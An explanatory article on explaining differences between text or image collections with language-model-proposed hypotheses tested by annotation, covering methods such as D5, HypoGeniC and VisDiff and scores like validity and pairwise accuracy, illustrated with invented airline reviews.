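# Explaining Datasets and Model Features with Natural-Language Hypotheses Tested by Annotation

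## What does it mean to explain a set of examples with a tested hypothesis?

Explanation by tested hypothesis is a way to find out how two sets of examples differ. A program, usually a large language model, reads examples from both sets and writes short, plain-language statements that may be true more often of one set than of the other. A second step checks each statement against examples the program has not read. The examples are mostly texts, such as reviews, speeches or chatbot answers, though some researchers use images. Without this method, a person comparing two large collections may have to read thousands of items before seeing a pattern.

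The target set contains the examples that someone wants explained, and the comparison set contains the examples they are compared with. A hypothesis is a statement that is true or false of a single example, such as "mentions lack of legroom". The proposer is the model or procedure that writes hypotheses, and the annotator is the person or model that labels whether a hypothesis is true of an example. Held-out examples are reserved for the test, so the proposer never reads them. If a hypothesis is true of 40% of the held-out target examples and 15% of the held-out comparison examples, its validity is the difference, 0.25.

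Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, set out the task in this propose-and-check form. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a few sentences from each of two groups and had it complete the phrase "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The second half describes a whole group, so nobody can check it by reading one sentence. The researchers therefore barred words like "group" and cut each completion off at the first comma or full stop. The method depends on this restriction, because an annotator can check a statement about individual examples hundreds of times and the labels can be counted. The 2022 annotator still compared two texts at a time, judging for instance which was more positive. Zhong,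 Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, moved to statements that are true or false of one text.

A comparison set determines what is worth mentioning about a set of examples. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that a description of one set alone is either trivial ("there are cars") or unmanageably long. For example, the hypothesis "is about a flight" distinguishes an airline's reviews from hotel reviews, but not from another airline's reviews.

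### What a list of words leaves undone

Analysts compared collections of text long before language models could write hypotheses, mostly by counting words. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed the problems with several ways of doing this, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's raw counts from the other's, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because Republicans had spoken more overall. Comparing proportions worked better and revealed a real difference in framing, with Republicans talking more about babies and Democrats more about women. But "to" still dominated the Democratic list, because differences in proportions vary most by chance for the most common words. The usual fix, deleting common words, would have removed "her", which matters in a debate on abortion. Monroe and colleagues instead recommended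 statistical models that shrink unreliable differences towards zero.

Their statistic is still in use. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) applies it to two groups of texts labelled CHANGED and UNCHANGED and lists the twenty most distinctive words of the CHANGED group. The authors read the list themselves and concluded that these words describe "anticipated failure or stagnation".

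Topic models also leave interpretation to the reader. These algorithms look for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, defines a topic as a probability distribution over a vocabulary. From 17,000 articles in the journal *Science*, a model with 100 topics produced one that began "human, genome, dna, genetic". The heading "Genetics" is a reader's interpretation, since the algorithm has no information about subjects. Topics are often harder to interpret than this one. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, added a word from outside the topic to a topic's top five words and asked people to pick the intruder. For a topic containing "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", 87.5% of people picked "taxis", which the model had included in the topic. The models that best predicted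 unseen documents often had less meaningful topics.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, treat a phrase such as "discusses the U.S. Election" as a function that returns 1 for a text that discusses the election and 0 for any other. Someone still has to interpret the words. Zhong and colleagues conceded in 2022 that a sentence in natural language has no canonical reading, and people from different social backgrounds disagree about what counts as offensive. But the disagreement now concerns one text at a time, so researchers can measure it.

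### One pass through the cycle

In a hypothetical example, an airline wants to know how reviews of its low-price subsidiary differ from reviews of the main airline. The subsidiary's reviews are the target set, and the main airline's reviews are the comparison set.

The proposer reads four reviews from each airline. Two of the subsidiary's passengers complain about their knees, one about a late departure and one about a baggage fee, while the main airline's passengers praise the food and the crew. The proposer writes three hypotheses that fit these reviews: "mentions lack of legroom", "complains about a delay" and "mentions an extra fee". The annotator then reads eight new reviews without knowing which airline each one concerns, and marks each hypothesis 1 if it holds for a review and 0 if it does not.

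| Held-out review | Airline | Legroom | Delay | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My knees were jammed against the next seat." | Subsidiary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two hours late, and no space for my legs." | Subsidiary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "I paid again to bring a small bag." | Subsidiary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Could not straighten my legs once." | Subsidiary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Kind crew, hot meal." | Main | 0 | 0 | 0 |
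| "We left an hour late." | Main | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Good films, but my legs had no room." | Main | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Easy boarding and a quiet cabin." | Main | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The legroom hypothesis holds for three of the four subsidiary reviews and one of the four others, so its validity is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The delay hypothesis scores 0. It looked good in the first batch only because of which reviews the proposer happened to read, an error that testing on held-out examples is meant to catch. The fee hypothesis scores 0.25 because of a single review. In the last step, selection, an analyst would drop the delay hypothesis, rank legroom first, and label many more reviews before drawing any conclusion about fees.

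In 2023, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison with real reviews of Air Canada and its budget subsidiary. Crowdworkers' judgements gave the hypothesis "mentions lack of legroom" a validity of 0.16. Real differences are often about that size or smaller.

Working systems vary the steps. Zhong and colleagues gave their proposer half of each corpus and kept the other half for the final test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare two models' answers to the same prompts. They split the data by prompt because two answers to one prompt can be so similar that a test on the second is hardly independent of the first. In some pipelines, such as the one in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a judge model first labels the proposer's own data, to discard hypotheses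 that fail there, and then labels held-out data to produce the reported scores.

### Reading the scores

Papers in this field report several standard measures of how well a hypothesis predicts which set an example came from. The values below are for the invented reviews.

| Measure | Meaning | Legroom | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the examples where the hypothesis holds that come from the target set | 0.75 | 1.00 |
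| Recall | Share of the target examples where the hypothesis holds | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of target examples labelled 1 and the share of comparison examples labelled 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| AUC | Chance that a random target example scores above a random comparison example, with ties counting half | 0.75 | 0.625 |
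| p-value | Chance of a gap at least this large if the hypothesis had nothing to do with the sets | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The fee hypothesis has perfect precision but explains the subsidiary's reviews poorly, because it applies to only one of the four. Balanced accuracy gives each set equal weight, which matters when one set is far larger than the other. If 95% of examples come from the comparison set, a rule that always predicts "comparison" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

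F1 is also useful for comparing two descriptions. In a test on encyclopedia entries, Zhong and colleagues matched the descriptions their method learned with the known topics. "Sports" and the reference topic "athlete" applied to nearly the same entries, for an F1 of 0.98, while "music" and "artist" had an F1 of only 0.37. Both pairs scored 0.50 on a measure of similarity in wording.

AUC equals balanced accuracy when labels are yes-or-no, so it adds information only when the annotator gives graded scores. Pope and colleagues show an annotator model a hypothesis about how two models differ and one answer, without revealing which model wrote it. The annotator rates from 0 to 100 whether the answer better fits the behaviour described for one model or the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than guessing, and 1 means they separate the two models' answers perfectly. When the researchers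 planted a known persona in one of the models, AUC averaged 0.94 on held-out prompts of the same kind as those that had produced the hypothesis.

The p-value of 0.24 for legroom means that 17 of the 70 possible ways to assign the eight reviews to the two airlines give a split at least as lopsided as the one in the table. Even the best of the three hypotheses therefore has only weak evidence, and eight reviews are far too few. Testing many hypotheses adds another problem, because anyone who tests sixty worthless ones at the usual 5% threshold should expect three to pass. Zhong and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction to the 21 discoveries they tested with crowdworkers and kept 13. Under this procedure, fewer than a tenth of those kept should be false.

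### Questions that fit the format

The question depends on how the examples are divided into two sets. In the simplest case, the sets are two existing corpora. For example, Zhong and colleagues compared presidential speeches on immigrants and found that the description "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" was true of Donald Trump's more often than Barack Obama's. Truetsch and colleagues propose dividing driving images by country, or by whether an accident followed.

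An analyst can also divide examples by an outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for hypotheses that predict clicks on headlines, the party of a congressional speaker and the rating in a restaurant review. They report that headlines mentioning surprise or shock drew more engagement, and headlines that asked the reader a question drew less. An outcome like clicks is a number, so the analyst does not need to split the data into two sets and can instead compare the average outcome where the hypothesis holds with the average where it does not. This difference is called the separation score.

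To explain a model's mistakes, we can use the inputs it gets wrong as the target set and those it gets right as the comparison set. We can also compare two models. Zhong and colleagues took two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, collected the inputs that only one of them got right, and found that informal language such as slang helped distinguish the inputs the first model got right from those the second got right.

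An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Algorithms can use embeddings to group texts into clusters, but the clusters have no names. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues took ten clusters of sentences, using each as a target set and all the other clusters as its comparison set. One author read twenty sentences per cluster and wrote his own description of each cluster. When crowdworkers annotated sentences using the descriptions, the accuracy in separating the two sets was 0.77 with his descriptions and 0.80 with the system's. The system's score includes some human help, because he had picked the best of its five suggestions for each cluster.

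The same method can explain a neuron, a unit in a neural network that computes one number, its activation, for each input. Inputs that activate the neuron strongly become the target set, other inputs become the comparison set, and a hypothesis might be "is military-related". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that ordinary neurons tend to encode many concepts at once, which makes a short description hard to find. Many researchers therefore work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These networks re-express a model's internal numbers, or a text's embedding, as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares these features to tags on a text. The features come without labels, so someone has to write and test a hypothesis for each one.

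### Three claims behind one sentence

The hypothesis "mentions lack of legroom" could be a fact about some reviews, a description of what a model feature responds to, or a reason passengers are unhappy. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

As a description of the data, the sentence means only that more of the subsidiary's reviews mention legroom, and the right test is to label held-out reviews. Even a modest claim like this can be useful. Researchers had long used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Zhong and colleagues' system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. The researchers checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its creators had indeed collected the sentences from those sources.

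Testing a claim about a feature instead means comparing the annotator's labels with the feature's activations, whichever airline the review concerns. Suppose an SAE feature activates on any review that contains the word "knees", including one from a passenger who has just had knee surgery. "Mentions lack of legroom" may separate the two airlines well and still describe this feature badly, because the feature doesn't activate when a cramped passenger writes "legs" instead. Movva and colleagues measure how well a description matches a feature separately from how well it predicts the outcome. For the match, they define precision as the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the feature, and recall as the share of feature-activating texts that contain the concept. They prove that a faithful enough description of a predictive feature must itself be predictive. The legroom example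 shows that a description can be predictive without being faithful to the feature.

Causal claims require the most evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's, with a validity of 0.08. This doesn't show that family matters more to women's happiness. Women may mention people of every kind more often, or the annotators may associate women with family and label accordingly. Accurate prediction doesn't establish a cause either. Monroe and colleagues objected in 2008 to programs that predict a senator's party from the senator's words, arguing that this reverses the process, since party plausibly shapes word choice and not the other way around.

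Supporting a causal claim usually requires changing something and observing the result. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues hypothesized that the spam messages in a popular dataset contain more hyperlinks. This was a claim about the data, so to test whether links also affected the decisions of a classifier trained on that dataset, they gave it ten of their own research messages, all with links. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links.

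## How does a language model propose hypotheses from examples?

A proposer can produce many bad hypotheses without much harm, because the annotator will filter them out, but if it misses the real difference, the annotator has no chance to test it. In the airline example, if the proposer had happened to receive only reviews about late departures, nobody would have tested "mentions lack of legroom". Research on proposers is therefore mostly about choosing which texts to show the model and giving it more than one try.

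### Ten texts per prompt

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Zhong and colleagues (2022) showed it only five texts from each set, followed by the unfinished sentence about group 1.

Five texts are often too few to reveal a real difference between groups. Suppose 20% of the subsidiary's reviews complain about legroom and 4% of the main airline's do, which gives a validity of 0.16, as with the real airlines. Five random reviews of the subsidiary will include two or more of these complaints only 26% of the time. The other 74% of prompts contain at most one, which gives the model little evidence of a pattern.

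Overlap between the sets makes this worse. Even the best hypothesis is false for some target examples, and a prompt that happens to contain several of them misleads the proposer. The researchers therefore picked representative texts. They trained RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, to predict which set each text came from, and ranked the texts by the model's confidence. A prompt made from the top-ranked texts shows the difference more clearly.

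They also prompted the model many times, using ten prompts built from the most confident 5% of texts, ten from the most confident 20% and ten from all the texts. They took two completions from each prompt, which gave 60 candidates. Repetition helps a lot. In the legroom example, ten prompts of random reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one with two or more complaints. But each prompt also contains coincidences, such as two passengers who both flew at Christmas, so repetition adds many false patterns to the list of candidates.

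Because of the restrictions on GPT-3's output, each candidate was one short statement about one text. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such a statement sometimes can't capture a difference with several aspects.

The annotator, UnifiedQA, then ranked the 60 candidates. UnifiedQA is a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each candidate, the researchers drew 400 random pairs, with one text from each set, and asked a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" They asked it twice per pair, swapping the two texts the second time, to cancel out any bias toward answering yes. A pair scored 1 if the annotator answered yes when sentence A was the target text and no after the swap, one half if it gave the same answer both times, and 0 if it got the order backwards. The system averaged each candidate's scores over the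 400 pairs and returned the five candidates with the highest averages.

The random draw matters because the texts in the prompts came largely from those the classifier ranked easiest to tell apart, so a score on them would exaggerate how well a hypothesis separates the full sets. Ranking the hypotheses for one pair of sets takes 48,000 answers, far too many to pay people for each time.

### Training on differences known in advance

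GPT-3 was trained to continue text, which is a rather different task from comparing two lists. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) could help, but there was no collection of paired sets with known differences to train on. Zhong and colleagues built one by starting with hypotheses and generating examples to fit them.

To create training data for the proposer, the researchers wrote ten hypotheses, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 five from the pool and added any new ones it produced, until they had 302. These ranged from shallow hypotheses, such as "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence", to ones that took more interpretation, such as "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each hypothesis. For "loves school", the obvious text is "I love school", which would train the proposer to look for repeated words. To avoid this, the researchers listed by hand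 the words GPT-3 could not use for each hypothesis, and got texts such as "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot."

The proposer also needed texts that don't fit the hypothesis. For a narrow hypothesis like "talks about microwaves", the researchers could use texts written for any other hypothesis. Many unrelated texts are in the past tense, so for "uses past tense" they wrote an opposite hypothesis, "uses future tense", and used its texts. Three crowdworkers judged whether each generated text fit its hypothesis, and the researchers kept those that a majority said did. When fewer than five texts remained, the researchers wrote more themselves.

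During fine-tuning, the proposer received five texts that fit a hypothesis and five that didn't, and learned to output that hypothesis. The researchers kept this training short and gentle to keep the model from memorising the 302 hypotheses. They trained the annotator on pairs from the same collection.

### The test on 54 tasks

The researchers tested five versions of the system on 54 existing datasets of texts sorted into two classes. Each dataset came with a human description of one class, such as "is against feminism". The researchers rated how close each version's top five descriptions came to the human one, without knowing which version had produced them.

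| Proposer | Re-ranked by annotator | Same meaning | Close | Share of the 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | No | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| 13 billion, no fine-tuning | Yes | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| 13 billion, fine-tuned | Yes | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| 175 billion, fine-tuned | Yes | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| Can only pick from the training hypotheses | Yes | 5 | 5 | 19% |

The last row is a check on memorisation. A system that could only repeat hypotheses from its training data would have scored 19%, so the fine-tuned proposers were not just repeating what they had seen in training.

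Re-ranking with a fine-tuned annotator raised the untuned proposer's result from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning the proposer as well raised it to 61%. Zhong and colleagues did not systematically test whether re-ranking still helps once the proposer is fine-tuned. But they noticed that the tuned proposer sometimes wrote something unrelated, repeated a training hypothesis or focused too narrowly on a single text in the prompt, and that the annotator helped remove these outputs.

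The 76% figure also depends on taking the best of five descriptions. When only the top-ranked description counted, the largest system came close to the human description on 59% of tasks. On the other hand, at least two good answers counted as failures. "Is a plot summary of a film" and "is a review of a movie" both got the lowest rating because they didn't match the human labels for the SUBJ dataset, though they describe its sentences more accurately than those labels do.

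GPT-3 is long out of date, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the mistakes are more instructive. The system's best description of texts about people who need shelter was "is about earthquake", and its best description of offensive texts was "is a Twitter hate-rant". These are real differences between the sets and may separate them quite well, but they aren't the differences the datasets' creators had in mind, and the proposer had no information about what those were.

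### Giving the proposer a goal

Two large collections nearly always differ in many ways. Suppose someone compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn which writing style earns high marks. The hypothesis "achieves higher scores" has perfect validity, since it is true of every high-scoring essay and no low-scoring one, but it is useless because it doesn't describe writing style.

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues added the user's goal to the task and called the new version D5. The proposer's prompt includes a description of where the two corpora came from and what the user wants to learn. The researchers also wrote a rubric for relevance. For the essay question, "write in first person" scores 2 because it describes a style, 'use the word "I"' scores 1 because it only points towards a style, and "argue for abortion" scores 0. They rated relevance separately from validity, so a hypothesis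 can do well on one and badly on the other.

Real corpora don't come with known right answers, so the researchers also built SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems that do. In each problem, the two corpora differ in two ways. For example, one might be in English and the other in French, while 60%, 80% or 100% of the first is about sports and the same share of the second is about art. If the goal is to compare topics, the right answer is "is sports-related" and language is a distractor. The distractor is hard to resist because it often separates the corpora better than the right answer does.

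The researchers then removed the goal, the annotator or both, and counted how often the system's output meant the same as the planted answer. Without an annotator, the system returned one of the proposer's hypotheses at random.

| Proposer | Goal and annotator | Annotator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 (a later GPT-3) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

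Both additions help, and they help more together. This makes sense because the annotator only checks whether a statement is true of a text and has no information about the goal. If the proposer offers "is in English", the annotator will rank it first, so the proposer needs the goal to keep that statement off the list. The 15% that GPT-4 achieved without a goal may be partly due to its prompts, which contained up to two example hypotheses of the right kind.

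The 27% is low for such simple problems partly because the marking was strict. A language model, Claude 1.3, judged whether the output was equivalent to the planted answer, and it was instructed to count "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as related but not equivalent. When related answers also counted, GPT-4 reached 53% with both additions and 24% with neither. On a version made from real *New York Times* articles, which differed in topic and location, it got 55% with both and 16% with neither under the strict marking. The scores depend heavily on the marking and the texts, but combining a goal with an annotator improved them in every version.

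For real questions, Zhong and colleagues collected 675 pairs of corpora, from airline reviews to rap lyrics, and wrote a goal for each pair. They generated 400 hypotheses for 100 of these problems, half from prompts that included the goal and half from prompts that didn't. Three of the authors rated the hypotheses for relevance without knowing which kind of prompt had produced each one. Including the goal raised the share of fully relevant hypotheses from 52% to 79% and lowered the share of irrelevant ones from 32% to 12%.

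Relevance is a matter of judgement, and the raters agreed only moderately. The authors' ratings averaged 1.68 with the goal and 1.20 without it. Crowdworkers' ratings averaged 1.56 and 1.44, a much smaller benefit, and barely correlated with the authors'. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the authors' and also showed a clear benefit. The goal therefore seems to help, but the size of the benefit depends on who rates relevance.

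D5 also changed the prompt, which by 2023 could hold up to 25 texts from each corpus. The researchers chose texts so that no single word was much more common on one side, because otherwise the proposer tended to report differences like "uses the word 'hey' more often", which a simple word count would find. A second prompt rewrote comparisons as statements about one text, turning "is more likely to include slang" into "includes slang". The system still produced some bad statements, such as "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful" when it compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta. Read literally, that can hardly be true of a Delta review, even one that complains about unfriendly staff.

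### Learning from wrong predictions

All of these systems propose hypotheses once and then filter them, so they cannot recover anything the first 60 candidates miss. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the proposer feedback. Its algorithm, HypoGeniC, keeps a bank of hypotheses, tests them on labelled examples one at a time, and writes new hypotheses from the examples that the current ones get wrong.

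The hypotheses are rules that link a property to an outcome, for example that hotel reviews mentioning a wedding or birthday are more likely to be genuine. A language model writes the first hypotheses from ten labelled examples, and these form a bank. For each further example, the algorithm picks the hypotheses with the highest rewards, and the model predicts the outcome separately with each one. If enough of these predictions are wrong, the algorithm puts the example in a separate store. When the store holds ten examples, the model proposes new hypotheses from them. The algorithm then adds the new hypotheses to the bank, drops the lowest-ranked ones and empties the store. In the larger of the two versions tested, the bank held 20 hypotheses, the algorithm tried the top ten on each example, and each update added five new ones.

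Ranking by accuracy alone would be unfair to newcomers. A hypothesis that has been right six times out of ten may be better or worse than 60%, and ten tests are too few to tell. Gamblers face the same problem with a row of slot machines, or "bandits", when they must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one they have hardly tried. HypoGeniC borrows a standard solution and computes

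reward = accuracy + α √(log *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of examples that have tested this hypothesis, *t* is the number of training steps so far, and α, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how much to favour the untried. Suppose that after 100 steps one hypothesis has been right on 56 of 80 examples and another on 6 of 10. Their accuracies are 0.70 and 0.60, but their rewards are 0.82 and 0.94, so the newer one ranks higher and gets more tests. If it is still right 60% of the time after 80 tests, at step 170, its reward will have fallen to 0.73. By then it ranks below the older hypothesis, and a better newcomer can push it out of the bank.

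There is decent evidence that the updates improve the hypotheses, but not that they improve them by much. Zhou and colleagues compared the final hypotheses with the initial ones on 300 new examples per task. In telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.3% with Claude 2.1 and from 60.3% to 68.0% with Mixtral. In predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, the average gain was 8.1 points, but GPT-3.5 accounted for nearly all of it, rising from 44.0% to 63.7%, while the other two models gained 4.0 and 0.6 points. GPT-3.5's large gain may mostly reflect a faulty baseline, because without updates the training examples didn't fit into its short context window. The margin of error was about five points either way, and the researchers reported the best result across several settings.

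The accuracy figures also depend on how well a language model applies each hypothesis. On an artificial task in which customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts, Mixtral found the rule but sometimes named a random colour for the sake of "variety".

Later results with GPT-4o suggest that no single way of refining hypotheses is best. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) compared HypoGeniC with a simpler loop that repeatedly revises hypotheses, on two tasks with hidden rules. The simpler loop scored 96.7 out of 100 on one task, where HypoGeniC scored 51.7, but HypoGeniC scored higher on the other, 73.3 to 50.0.

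Another option is to train the proposer on its own best hypotheses. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had Flan-T5, a small open model, propose eight hypotheses for each of 30,000 small problems and score them, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. The average validity of its hypotheses rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own labels, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 by crowdworkers' labels. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore in hypotheses that the model would accept but people would not, which is a risk whenever the same model proposes and judges.

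### From texts to images

The same approach works for images if they are first captioned. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, in which a captioning model, BLIP-2, describes individual images from both sets, and a language model proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, then ranks the proposals on the images themselves. The original version ran three rounds, each using ten different images to produce ten candidates, so CLIP ranked 30 in total.

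The captions are the method's main weakness. The language model never sees the pictures, so it can't propose a difference that no caption mentions, and BLIP-2's captions tend to be generic. If BLIP-2 writes "a dog on a couch" for every picture in both sets, the language model can't learn that one set has only puppies. CLIP could have confirmed that difference, but it only tests differences that the language model proposes. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the individual captions with a graph describing each whole set, and reports better difference descriptions in five of six cases. That is a small sample, but it is consistent with the captions being the main weakness.

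### Which limits remain

The most obvious limit in 2022 was that prompts had to be short, but this limit has eased. Including 25 reviews from the subsidiary instead of five raises the chance of seeing at least two legroom complaints from 26% to 97%, and current models can read far more than 25 reviews. Reading everything still takes a lot of compute, since the corpora in D5 average about 17,000 texts each, and more examples don't always help. On HypoGeniC's real-world tasks, accuracy sometimes peaked at 25 or 100 training examples and was no better at 200.

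Some newer systems give the proposer a summary of the dataset along with a few examples. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), the proposer receives the dataset's structure, the distribution of each variable, some sampled rows, and a description of the tests that another program can run. A summary covers the whole dataset, unlike a few examples. But somebody has to decide what to summarise, which is easier for a table with named columns than for a collection of reviews.

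Noise and irrelevant properties seem harder to overcome. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on artificial datasets with planted rules and measured what share of the rules each model recovered. In the easiest setting, with one relevant property and no noise, HypoGeniC with a DeepSeek reasoning model found 93.8%. Its share fell to 40.0% when noisy outcomes made some examples break the rule, and to 38.3% when the datasets had added irrelevant properties instead. Rules that combined two properties caused little trouble, but when rules combined four, even the best model found only 38.8%. All four models also did worse when the texts implied the relevant property without stating it.

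These models were of the GPT-4o-mini generation, and current ones would probably do better, especially on the more complicated rules. Noise is a different problem, because if a third of the examples break a rule, a small sample contains less evidence for it, whoever reads the sample. A stronger model can only make up for that by reading more examples or guessing well.

A language model can propose correct hypotheses without learning them from the examples, because it has expectations about the world before it reads any data. Liu and colleagues measured this by asking models for hypotheses without showing them any examples. On easy versions of a college admissions task and a shoe sales task, every model recovered more than half of the planted rules. On tasks about elections and personality, none reached 20%. A hypothesis such as "students with an A in maths get in" is therefore little evidence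 that the model learned anything from the data. The researchers then reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. Three of the four models still found the simple reversed rules, which they could only have got from the examples. With more complex rules, the average recovery rate was below 15%. An analyst can run the same check on real data by removing the examples, asking the model for hypotheses, and seeing which ones it still proposes.

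Duplicate hypotheses also waste effort. D5 returned "mentions the staff being rude and unhelpful" alongside a second hypothesis about rude, unprofessional staff. In a small trial for the same project, about a third of the valid hypotheses were variations on another one. Ranking makes this worse because paraphrases get nearly equal scores, so five versions of one good hypothesis can fill a list of five. HypoGeniC has an optional step that records which training examples each hypothesis predicts correctly, measures how similar these records are, and picks the most accurate group of hypotheses in which no two have records that are too similar. This catches paraphrases that share no words, but it can also discard a hypothesis with a different meaning if it is right about the same examples. For instance, "Is about earthquake" and "people need shelter" could easily be treated as duplicates this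 way.

Nobody has the full list of true hypotheses for real data, so it is hard to measure how much proposers miss. Liu and colleagues estimated this indirectly by fine-tuning a Llama model to predict the outcomes without using hypotheses. On new examples from the same source, the best set of hypotheses was 8.7 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so the hypotheses had missed usable patterns. On examples from a different source, the two were about equally accurate. Some of the missed patterns were therefore probably specific to one dataset, and an analyst might not want them.

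Scoring proposals against planted answers can be unreliable, because a proposer may find something true that nobody planted, or name the right variables but get the direction wrong. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tries to handle both cases with OpenHypBench, a benchmark for tables of data. The researchers start from public datasets and generate new data with causal mechanisms that only the evaluator knows, so they can check a proposal against the mechanism itself instead of matching its wording to a list. Some of the mechanisms are designed to mislead a hasty reader, such as an effect that holds in only one subgroup, or a trend that reverses once the data are split into groups.

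## How do labels on examples become a score?

For each hypothesis, the annotator gives every example one label, and a score reduces those labels to a single number. Researchers use several scores, and the same labels can rate well on one and poorly on another.

In the airline example, eight reviews were too few to conclude anything about fees. Suppose the analyst now has 200 new reviews of each airline, and "mentions an extra fee" is true of 60 of the subsidiary's reviews (30%) and 28 of the main airline's (14%). Annotators make mistakes, but assume here that every label is correct.

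### Validity and pairwise accuracy

Validity is the average label in the target set minus the average label in the comparison set, here 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the hypothesis is true more often in the comparison set. Labels can also be fractions. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues asked three crowdworkers how certain they were that a statement was true of a text, and averaged their answers into a label between 0 and 1.

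The 2022 measure, pairwise accuracy, uses pairs of texts, one from each set. It is the chance that the target text fits the hypothesis better than the comparison text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhong and colleagues asked the annotator about each pair in both orders, always asking whether the first text fits better, and computed

pair score = ½ (answer with target text first − answer with comparison text first + 1)

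where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. An annotator that always answers yes therefore scores ½ on every pair.

For yes-or-no labels, with ties counted as half, pairwise accuracy is always (1 + validity)/2. Let *a* be the label of a random target text and *b* the label of a random comparison text. The pair scores 1 if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, 0 if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and ½ if the labels are equal, so its score is always (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Over all pairs, *a* averages to the mean label in the target set and *b* to the mean label in the comparison set. Validity is the difference between these means, so the average score is (1 + validity)/2.

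For the fee hypothesis, this gives 0.58. Counting pairs directly gives the same answer. The target review alone mentions a fee in 0.30 × 0.86 = 25.8% of pairs, the comparison review alone does in 9.8%, and the other 64.4% are ties. Adding half of the ties (32.2%) to the 25.8% gives 58%.

The formula doesn't hold for graded labels. If an annotator gives every target text 0.6 and every comparison text 0.5, validity is 0.1, but the target text scores higher in every pair. The formula also fails when the annotator compares two texts directly, because someone who reads two cheerful reviews can still judge which is more cheerful. The pairwise accuracies from 2022 therefore don't convert exactly into validities.

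### Which question each score answers

| Score | Question | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | How much more common are fee mentions in the subsidiary's reviews? | 0.30 − 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise accuracy | In a random pair, how often does the subsidiary's review fit better? | (1 + 0.16)/2 | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | How well do fee mentions sort reviews by airline, if both airlines count equally? | (0.30 + 0.86)/2 | 0.58 |
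| Precision | If a review mentions a fee, how likely is it to be about the subsidiary? | 60/88 | 0.68 |
| Recall | What share of the subsidiary's reviews mention a fee? | 60/200 | 0.30 |
| F1 | Are precision and recall both high? | 120/288 | 0.42 |
| Separation score | How much does the average target variable differ between reviews that mention a fee and reviews that don't? | 60/88 − 140/312 | 0.23 |

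The separation score uses a target variable that is 1 for reviews of the subsidiary and 0 for reviews of the main airline. Of the 88 reviews that mention a fee, 68% are about the subsidiary, compared with 45% of the other 312.

Validity and separation measure the same association in opposite directions. If *p* is the share of all examples for which the hypothesis holds and *q* is the share that belong to the target set, then

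separation = validity × *q*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

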